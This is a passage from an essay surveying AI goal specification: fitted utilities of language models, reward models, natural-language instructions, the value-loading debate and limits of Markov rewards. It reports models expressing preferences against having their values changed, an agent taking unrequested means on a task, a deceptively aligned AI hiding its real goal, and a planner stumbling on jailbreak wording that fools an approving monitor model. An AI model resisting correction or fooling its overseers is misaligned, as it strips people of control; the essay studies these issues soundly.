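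Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models' preferences fit expected utility. They offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility a model gave the lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in models with higher exam scores (a correlation of −0.87). This is stronger evidence than a consistent ranking, which doesn't constrain how an agent treats gambles. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

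Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though its answer may well contradict this ranking if someone asks about it directly.

One experiment looked for stored utility by training linear probes, simple formulas that try to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the fitted utility of each outcome. In a model with 1 billion parameters the probes did little better than chance, but in one with 70 billion they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. So a large model seems to hold information from which its as-if utility can be read. This is weaker than premise 2 requires, because a network that only registers how good or bad a piece of news sounds might give the same result. To show that the model uses this information in choosing, researchers would have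 to alter that information and see the choices change.

### What forced choices hide

When a language model must answer with a single token, a word or piece of a word, it gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster point out that this procedure is exactly a random-utility model that economists have used since the 1970s. We can therefore assign a utility to each option in a single question for any language model that answers this way, much as in Shah's construction. These utilities are informative about the system only if they stay the same when irrelevant features of the question change.

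The order of the options is one such feature. When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50-50 split, and the utilities then fit much better. The interpretation suits this example well, but it means the method turns one kind of inconsistency into an acceptable preference before measuring how consistent the preferences are.

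Critics therefore let the models decline to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences, it also offered the options "equal preference" and "depends", and the models chose one of these 48.2% to 100% of the time.

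The difference between these two answers matters for the theorem because indifference is compatible with completeness, while "depends" may mean that the system has no settled ranking of the pair. A test that accepts only "A" or "B" can't detect a missing ranking, so it partly builds in the completeness it is supposed to find.

However, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that when models in tests of social bias could choose "prefer not to answer", the preferences in their remaining answers rarely shifted by more than 5 percentage points. Forcing a choice may therefore exaggerate how much a model ranks its options without determining which ones it appears to favour.

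A different check is to change the outcomes themselves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used outcomes from the original study to build 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most desirable. They compared each version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome after it improves, so the curve showing how often the model chooses the ladder's outcome should never fall as the versions improve. On average, only 59.5% of the models' curves passed this test, although the models ordered the versions correctly 97% of the time when comparing them directly.

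Most curves rose overall, but the test is strict, and a single dip anywhere in seven steps counts as a failure. The results by model size are stronger evidence against the original claim. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three pass rates, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it.

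### How far the preferences reach

Mazeika and colleagues had found that translation, typing errors, different labels and long stretches of unrelated computer code made little difference to the utilities. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the model's task. They had five models make the same choices with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

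The overall order of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The team also compared exchange rates, the ratios between utilities, after setting the utility of "no change" to zero, since these ratios are meaningless without a fixed zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none when no task was stated.

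Someone could restore consistency by treating "a death prevented, while writing a school essay" as a separate outcome, just as counting "a banana at time 1" separately made the fruit trader's choices consistent. In both examples, each added distinction makes the utility function predict less about untested situations.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect anything besides their answers to questions about preferences. They first confirmed that fitted utilities predict the choices of seven newer models, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

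The ranking of outcomes predicts one kind of choice very well, but it had no detectable effect on the models' effort. Judges who didn't know which entry was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because when they were simply urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. They also took some account of consequences, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

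Preferences between tasks seem to have more influence on what models do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start on the one they picked. Given a short and a long version of the same task, the models were more likely to choose the short one for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

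More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of questions taken mostly from Quora. The correlation weakened only to −0.60 when Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong bias towards one answer position ("A" or "B"). On a set of professional tasks, however, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which could easily be chance. Two groups have therefore found support for a link between capability and coherence, but its strength varies with the test, and position bias in weak models accounts for part of it.

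### A utility function that nobody wrote

As-if utility functions approximate language models' choices well over some ranges and poorly over others. Nobody wrote these functions, and their values were unknown until researchers fitted them. Some conflict with the developers' interests. Customers want AI to do tedious work and, as Wang and colleagues note, training often rewards models for doing it, but the models avoid it when they can.

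This is evidence against premises 2 and 4 as claims about what a maximiser needs, because a system can come fairly close to maximising a function that nobody specified. It doesn't follow that people can get the function they want without specifying anything. The exchange rates between lives suggest otherwise, since no developer asked for them.

People can change an as-if utility without writing it in symbols. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens, collected its votes on pairs of outcomes, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer in the same proportions. On questions left out of the training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the training targeted answers to forced choices, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that the improvement will carry over to other behaviour. An engineer who shifts an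 as-if utility has to check each kind of behaviour separately, whereas editing a stored utility function changes everything the system computes from it.

The function that best fits a trained system can change when the system moves from a school essay to a news article. A safety guarantee that depends on that function would therefore need evidence from each setting in which people use the system.

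Mazeika and colleagues report a finding that resembles Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its utility function. They asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Models with higher exam scores tended to disfavour large reversals more, with a correlation of −0.64. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the team does not take them to show that current models actively resist being changed. But they show that a system can express a preference for keeping its values even though nobody has written those values down and it may have no single stored function to protect.

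## Goals learned from examples or stated in ordinary language

The as-if utilities of language models are by-products of training that researchers discover afterwards. Developers also make scoring functions on purpose, by fitting a neural network to people's judgements instead of writing a formula. These networks directly test premise 3, that a computer can contain a goal only as definitions ending in machine primitives, and premise 4, that someone must write those definitions before the system runs.

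### Fitting a reward model to human judgements

A reward model is a network that takes a description of an outcome and returns a single number. For a chatbot, the outcome is a reply to a request, and for the coffee robot it could be a video of one trip from the kitchen. People struggle to score outcomes out of ten consistently from one day to the next, so developers usually show them two outcomes and ask which is better.

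The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outcomes, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Suppose the network gives a score of 3 to a trip that delivers the coffee and leaves the carpet clean, and 1 to a trip that delivers it and leaves mud. The difference is 2, and e^(−2) is about 0.135, so the predicted probability that a judgement will favour the clean trip is 1/1.135, or about 0.88.

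Training starts from arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the judge's choice. With a difference of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the judge picks the clean trip and 2.13 if the judge picks the muddy one. A computer adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, which tends to raise the scores of outcomes that judges choose and lower the scores of those they reject. After many thousands of comparisons, the network can score outcomes that no judge has seen. Developers can then use it as the reward function to train another system.

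Like any neural network that scores outcomes, a reward model is formal but not symbolic, since it contains no readable definition of mud or coffee. People wrote the loss, the training code and the instructions to the judges. But the same one-line loss could be used to rank poems, so everything specific to coffee and carpets comes from the judges' choices. No judge wrote the function either, and someone has to run it to find out how it scores a new video.

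A reward model is therefore another counterexample to the strong reading of premise 3, which requires a definition that a person could write down. It also weakens premise 4, because although people must still supply something in advance, they can supply examples.

A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function gets its scale from choices between gambles, whereas a reward model's Bradley-Terry scores get theirs from how reliably judges agree. If 95% of judges prefer a full cup of coffee to a slightly less full one, and 95% prefer a scratched floor to a burned-out kitchen, the difference in score is about 2.94 in both cases. A planner that treated these scores as utilities would value a little extra coffee as highly as saving the kitchen. So a reward model has the form of a utility function, but it can rank every pair of outcomes correctly and still be a poor guide to decisions involving risk.

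### Millidge's case that goals about the world must be learned

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that for goals about the real world, learned functions are the only practical option. He writes the textbook maximiser as a short program that reads its sensors, updates its estimate of the state of the world, generates plans, simulates and scores their outcomes, and carries out the best plan. Engineers can see roughly how to build most of these parts with machine learning. The scoring step, however, requires what Millidge calls a "utility oracle", a built-in function that can give a consistent value to any state of the world.

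To write this function for a machine that maximises paperclips, we first have to decide what the function takes as input. Millidge considers two possibilities.

The function could count the paperclips in the machine's observations. We would then need to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the machine's sensors. Paperclips would also stop counting whenever the machine looked away, so it would score higher by watching the ones it had than by going to make more. And if it installed a better camera, the function might stop working.

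The function could instead take as its input the machine's estimate of the state of the world, which includes paperclips that are out of sight. But a learning machine develops its own way of representing the world, and we would have to define the function in terms of that representation before the representation existed. The representation may also change as the machine learns more.

Millidge concludes that a capable agent will need a learned function u_θ(x), where x is a state and θ is a set of parameters fitted to examples of states and their values. He makes the usual exception for games such as chess and Go, but even there a program has to evaluate unfinished positions. The chess computer Deep Blue used a formula written by people, and AlphaGo, a later Go program, used a neural network's estimate.

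Millidge admits that he can't prove the claim. One possible way around it is to write the function in human concepts, such as "number of paperclips", and then connect those concepts to the machine's representation. He replies that if the connection is learned from examples, the result is still a learned function with an extra step. That seems right, although the extra step could help overseers, who could at least read the formula.

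Learning doesn't remove every difficulty. A reward model that scores camera images can't account for anything the camera can't see, and neither can a handwritten function, so a robot could earn a high score by pushing a rug over the mud. The advantage of learning is that developers can wait until the machine has a representation, fit the function to it, and refit it if the representation changes.

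Millidge also concludes that if an AI's values and its knowledge of the world are both held in similar neural networks trained in the same way, its values should extend to new situations about as well as its knowledge does. The weak point is that the AI is likely to get fewer corrections to its values. A robot that misjudges the width of a doorway finds out on its next trip, but it learns that it has misjudged how much people mind mud only if somebody tells it.

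### Giving instructions in plain English

People usually say what they want rather than showing it by ranking videos. The forum post on the coffee function discusses stating a machine's goals in ordinary language, but raises the objection that the machine must already be motivated to obey before an instruction can have any effect.

In 2013, Rob Bensinger of MIRI developed the objection that programmers could simply tell a superintelligence to be friendly, since it would understand the instruction perfectly. The answer, which MIRI later gave Davis as well, is that understanding an instruction doesn't supply the motivation to follow it, so programmers would first have to build in the disposition to act on it. Adding the instruction "obey my instructions" doesn't help, because the machine would need the same disposition to follow that one. The proposal therefore assumes a system that already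 interprets requests as intended and carries them out.

A language model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to answer requests. If someone asks it for a coffee recipe, it may continue with more questions of the kind people post on cooking forums. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum essay, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as the turning point. OpenAI made InstructGPT in 2022 by training versions of GPT-3 on human feedback about how well they followed instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

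This result supports half of Bensinger's objection. The larger model had far more capacity to learn about language and the world, yet it was less useful to someone giving it instructions, so knowledge and the disposition to obey are separate. But OpenAI created that disposition without defining "coffee", "recipe" or anything else users might mention, and the disposition carried over to requests that weren't in the training data. A system needs a learned specification before it can use a natural-language one, but it doesn't need a symbolic one at any stage.

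Once a model can follow instructions, ordinary language can also shape its further training. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published later in 2022, people write a list of principles in English, and the model uses them to produce its own training data. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, makes the stronger claim that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. If so, ordinary language is more than a convenient substitute for a formula. But LaCroix does not claim that it is sufficient, so a fluent system could still be badly aligned.

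Even an obedient system has to fill in much that an instruction leaves unsaid. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point out that a friend who goes to get you coffee won't bring raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although you never ruled these out. An AI agent might buy a coffee plantation, or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. They distinguish such misreadings from cases where the agent does exactly what the user wanted but causes harm in the process, for instance by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. The coffee robot that ruins the carpet is an example of the second kind.

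These examples are invented, and Schneier and Raghavan are proposing a way to measure such behaviour, not reporting how common it is. They do describe one real case, in which the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. While he was away, it found the bug after opening browsers, writing its own screenshot tool and setting up a local web server to collect measurements.

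*Alignment is proven tractable* is more optimistic and holds that language models are mostly not too literal. In its example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and the chatbot suggests asking the child's parents. The two assessments are compatible. Willison's agent understood the request as well as the chatbot understood the child. The difficulty was judging which means the request allowed, which people rarely specify. That judgement matters more once a model can operate a browser or a bank account.

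A request can also be mistaken rather than incomplete. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) examines users whose stated goals rest on false beliefs about a robot's situation or abilities. Someone might tell the coffee robot to use the hallway because they wrongly think the door is unlocked. The wording of the request won't reveal the error, so the system has to compare the request with what it knows and ask a question. The paper notes that language models, like earlier AI agents, can fail such users, and tests whether the models can come up with questions that reveal the real goal.

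### Have language models solved value specification?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. His claim was specifically about obtaining an explicit function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person does. A system could understand human values and still be useless for this purpose, because it might lie or refuse to answer. GPT-4 does answer, usually sensibly, so on his argument developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer as the score. Barnett explicitly did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

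The long argument that followed covered three questions: whether anyone can write down the value function, whether its evaluations stay accurate when a powerful system optimises for them, and whether a system containing the function acts on it. Barnett's evidence mainly concerns the first.

Much of the argument was over Yudkowsky's older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out. The person also wanted her alive and unburned, and a complete list of such conditions would be very long. Barnett took the essay to mean that getting all these judgements into a machine would be hard, and argued that GPT-4 now supplies them. He also quoted Soares, who had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

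Yudkowsky rejected this reading. In a preface he added to the essay, he explains that the essay is about how complex human values are, which matters for the goals an AI must have, not for what it can predict. In the discussion with Barnett, he wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the device but don't address the main obstacle.

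One participant condensed Barnett's proposal into a piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. The specification would be very short, with symbolic code calling a learned function. Another participant replied that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short. Defenders of the proposal answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and share its knowledge. That is a real advantage, but the objection is also fair, because the safety of a specification this easy to write depends entirely on who or what answers.

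J. D. Pressman (2025) stated Barnett's side most boldly in *jdp reviews IABIED*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Pressman wrote that Bostrom's problem of loading human values into a machine before it becomes superintelligent "has basically been solved". Critics of Pressman's similar claim in *Varieties of Doom* objected that Bostrom had always expected a superintelligence to understand what its programmers meant. Pressman replied that what matters is whether the system gains this understanding while people can still change its goals.

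Barnett and Pressman therefore have the better case on whether anyone can write the function down, at least for everyday situations and at about the level of an ordinary person's judgement. People no longer need to write it in symbols, which they still can't do.

### Whether the verdicts hold up under optimisation

Soares considered everyday dilemmas the wrong test. GPT-4 can correctly answer his example, in which a woman is in labour and her driver discovers that the car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part was to identify something that remains good when a superintelligence pursues it as hard as it can. A maximiser looks for the outcome with the highest score, which may be unlike anything people have judged, and a function that is reliable on familiar cases can be badly wrong about such an outcome.

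Soares proposed a test that he expected the next generation of models to fail. Developers would train a model only on data from 1990 or earlier and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. It would be a good sign if the model proposed an indirect answer, such as having the machine work out what people would want after careful reflection. Soares added that even if a model succeeded, its own idea of human values would not be a safe target, because small errors in how it imagines people reasoning could lead to very different conclusions.

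Barnett thought that demanding better-than-human moral judgement was unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI's members had written in earlier essays. He may be right about those essays, but how accurate a function needs to be depends on the system that optimises it, regardless of what people expected at the time.

Pressman accepts this point. *jdp reviews IABIED* then denies that a human-level value model solves alignment, because whatever evaluates a plan must be able to tell whether the plan is good or merely looks good. A person with no engineering training can't do that for the design of a chemical plant, and no person could do it for a superintelligence's plans. The value model would have to become superhuman too, and Pressman doubts that anyone knows how to extend human values reliably to situations so far from ordinary experience.

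*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the worry to every fixed specification, including principles written in English. It argues that optimising towards any fixed representation of values is not enough for alignment that lasts as systems become more capable and autonomous, although it finds no reason to abandon current methods for AI used as a tool. A learned function can be just as fixed as a handwritten one. If developers freeze a reward model after training, later objections from the people it affects don't change its scores.

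The function can be less accurate if the system isn't meant to maximise it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes aiming for AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error than trying to get an AI's long-term values exactly right. The most important motivations would then be those that lead the AI to reject rogue actions. It is easier to recognise that breaking into an airline's database is unacceptable than to rank every possible future. But the AI would still have to recognise a break-in when a clever plan made it look like routine maintenance.

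### Knowing a value and acting on it

Bensinger argues that it is easier to give an AI knowledge of values than the values themselves, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI with a serious flaw in its reasoning will make mistakes in astrophysics, economics and psychology, and the results will expose them. But an AI that is indifferent to human welfare may do as well in all three fields as one that cares about it.

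A commenter called 1a3orn replied that developers can choose which mistakes training penalises. If they reward a model for acting well in half of its training examples, a bad preference will lower its reward as much as a false belief. For example, a model that learns never to lie will lose reward on examples where lying would protect someone from the Nazis, until it learns that exception.

Bensinger replied with an example in which developers want an AI to value diamonds, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi and believes that producing diamonds is the best way to get what it wants. It behaves exactly like an AI with the intended goal, so training doesn't correct it. The objection is sound for a system that already has its own goal and reasons about its training. 1a3orn's point is stronger for the earlier stages, when training is still shaping the system's goals. Which argument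 applies depends on whether developers can instil good dispositions before the system can reason strategically about them.

Experiments with language models show that conduct can change while knowledge stays in place. *Alignment is proven tractable* describes how a model trained narrowly to write insecure code also becomes unpleasant and misaligned on unrelated tasks, though there is no reason to think it has forgotten what people value. The essay takes such results as a sign that models generalise their values much as people do, which is encouraging when the training is good but alarming when it isn't.

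A 2026 reply to Pressman bases its case on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training normally prevents. Users can jailbreak every language model. The reply argues that value loading means getting a system to internalise its values, and that a system hasn't done so if the right text can put it into an unaligned mode. It grants that current models understand human values to some extent and act on them by default, which it calls a "weak value preference".

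Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably an overstatement and that "generalize" would have been better than "internalize". He meant that developers now have a usable description of human values, where they previously had none. A person can accurately describe the values of people they disagree with, and developers could use a model's description to guide another system even if neither system had deeply internalised those values. He also expects a complete agent to have further components that notice when something is going wrong and interrupt it.

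The standard in the jailbreak argument is too strict as a definition, because it would exclude people too. Someone can trick or drug a kind person into doing harm, and we don't conclude that the person was never kind. The standard is more reasonable as an engineering standard, since attackers can try thousands of inputs on the same model and reuse any that work.

Jailbreaks are also a problem for Pressman's fallback. If a planner submits its plans to a language model for approval, the model reads the text of each plan. A planner searching for high-scoring plans may therefore come across wording that works as a jailbreak, and the model would approve a plan it would have rejected if the plan were described more plainly.

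## Goals that a given formal language cannot express

Whether people write a goal by hand or fit it to human judgements, it ends up in some formal language, and that language limits which goals they can give a system. Someone may know exactly what they want and still be unable to state it in that language. In Haddawy and Hanks's rocks example, a mild case, a single goal formula can't rank three tons above two. Researchers have studied this failure most closely in the reward functions of reinforcement learning.

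### Markov rewards and the reward hypothesis

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is a Markov decision process, which has six parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a start state
- a reward function R(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

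A policy π chooses an action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action (some versions add the next state). Earlier events affect it only if the state records them. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet been served. This reward isn't Markov if the state shows only current requests and deliveries. Most learning algorithms assume Markov rewards because they can then evaluate a state regardless of how the agent reached it.

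The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If Markov rewards could express every such goal, a designer with a clear goal would only have to find the right reward function R.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They define a task in three ways:

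- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make every acceptable policy better than every other policy.
- An ordering of policies, which might mark some as great, some as good and some as ones to avoid.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. An example is "reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least a subgoal in under 20".

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, and an ordering over trajectories. It proves that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. One is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

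The simplest case needs only two states. Suppose the coffee robot alternates between desks A and B whatever it does, and puts a cup on the left or right side of each. The owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it is the same at both desks. The discounted number of visits to each desk is therefore the same under every policy. If the robot starts at desk A and γ is 0.9, that number is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26 for desk A and 0.9 + 0.9³ + … ≈ 4.74 for desk B.

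Let x be the extra reward for choosing left over right at desk A, multiplied by 5.26. Let y be the extra reward for choosing left over right at desk B, multiplied by 4.74. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of "always right" to 0. The four policies then have these values:

| Side at desk A | Side at desk B | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | x + y |
| Right | Right | 0 |
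| Left | Right | x |
| Right | Left | y |

Both matching policies must beat both mismatched ones. For "always right", this requires x and y to be negative. For "always left", it requires x + y to be greater than x, so y must be positive. But y can't be both, so no Markov reward expresses the task.

Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions at one desk turns one task into the other. They show that changing the discount factor or the transitions doesn't make the task expressible.

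A reward can express this goal if the state also records where the robot put the last cup. The reward is then 1 whenever the robot uses the same side as last time and 0 otherwise, including for the first cup. A robot that keeps to one side earns 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9. Each change of side loses one of these rewards, so the robot earns the maximum of 9 only by never switching. The proof no longer applies because the robot's choice at one desk now affects the state in which it arrives at the next.

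Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists, which is harder to see in larger environments. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy earns it. If the environment is known, those numbers can be calculated, and the requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. A linear program, a standard method for solving such inequalities, then finds the rewards that separate the two groups by the largest margin. If no positive margin is possible, no Markov reward expresses the task. If rewards can be any real number, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows manageably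 with the size of the problem.

The team ran this algorithm on random sets of policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the two-state example is not an isolated case, but tests on random sets give little indication of how often the problem affects tasks that people want done. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests that when the algorithm finds a set inexpressible, the state may be leaving out something the task depends on, as it left out the position of the last cup in the two-desk example.

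### What a goal must satisfy to have a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories of what an agent observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a utility function u over histories represents them. We can then define the reward for a new step t after a history h as the change in utility:

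r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so every goal that satisfies the four axioms has a reward function. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, for any step t and any two histories A and B that could follow it:

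u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse which is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward represents a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. The two-desk task violates the fifth axiom because the better side for the second cup is whichever side the first cup went on.

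They set aside another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so on this account nobody can prefer one to the other. That is reasonable for goals about what happens, but a person responsible for a robot may still care what it would do in a situation that hasn't come up.

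Memory can't help with goals that violate one of the original four axioms, since these have no utility function. Some goals that limit an average are like this. Suppose a robot must deliver as much coffee as possible while keeping its expected number of spills per trip to 0.1 or less. A fast route delivers with probability 0.95 but causes 0.15 spills on average, and a slow one delivers with probability 0.80 and causes 0.05. Only the slow route is allowed. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot makes the trip. The fast route's average falls to 0.075 spills, which is within the limit, so it becomes the better choice. Adding the same chance of no trip to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

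### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three families of goals that people might realistically have. They first note that if a task is a single policy with a fixed action for each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The owner of the coffee robot could reward it for using the left side at both desks. They consider this too weak a test, because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. The reward must therefore also rank imperfect policies correctly. Under the owner's reward, if a lamp blocks the left side of desk A and the robot has to use the right side there, it still earns more by using the left side of desk B, which gives the owner a mismatched pair.

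The first family consists of goals with several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the intended ranking of policies only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot express the goals of giving one objective absolute priority, maximising the lowest score, meeting as many thresholds as possible, or maximising one objective while keeping another at or above a minimum.

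A designer may also want a system to avoid risk, for example by preferring a reliable total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. A utility function over whole runs can express this preference. If utility is the square root of the total reward, the safe option scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can produce totals transformed in this way across all conceivable runs, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank all runs identically, their totals can differ only in scale and zero point.

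Risk-sensitive goals can also require memory that the state lacks, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running quantity called "stock" to the state, which lets an algorithm optimise a wider range of these goals.

Skalse and Abate's last family, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known building, a designer can list the rooms from which there is no way back and penalise the robot for entering them, but the list would be wrong in a building whose doors lock differently. Skalse and Abate prove that for each environment some Markov reward captures a given modal task, but that no single reward captures it in every environment unless the task depends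 only trivially on what is possible. They can still write the task formally by letting the reward take the transition function as a third input. Specialised algorithms already exist for some tasks in all three families.

A goal that gives absolute priority to safety needs a reward made of two numbers rather than one, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. The agent first compares options by their probability of staying safe, and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Such preferences violate continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no defence based on ruinous trades.

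This rule is precise, but following it could be unwise. Two routes to the kitchen almost never carry exactly the same risk, so a robot that gave safety absolute priority would hardly ever take the coffee into account. Most people who say "safety first" probably want a very large but finite penalty on danger, and an ordinary reward can express that.

A more radical objection is that some values can't be compared at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the reward hypothesis holds only for goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that animals' goals don't fit a single reward either, because their drives act as minimum requirements, which violate independence much as the limit on spills does. Having several drives wouldn't be a problem by itself, since a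 fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number.

### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a language for goals about whole runs. It adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The owner of the coffee robot might write:

always (request → eventually coffee)

The formula is true of a run if coffee eventually follows every request. A policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true.

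Researchers can train agents on history-dependent goals with a reward machine, a small automaton that keeps track of the relevant part of the past. For Gaon and Brafman's coffee reward, the machine needs only two states, "no order" and "order pending". A request moves it to "order pending". A delivery then earns 1 and moves it back, but a delivery when there is no order earns nothing. The robot chooses its actions based on both the room and the machine's state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes these machines as adding enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, as recording the last cup did for the two desks. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, had already automated this step for rewards written in temporal logic.

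Temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express goals that the other cannot. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating a goal and determine, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express everything the second can. A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a run, so in an environment without chance it can't rank three policies as best, middling and worst, which a Markov reward can do easily.

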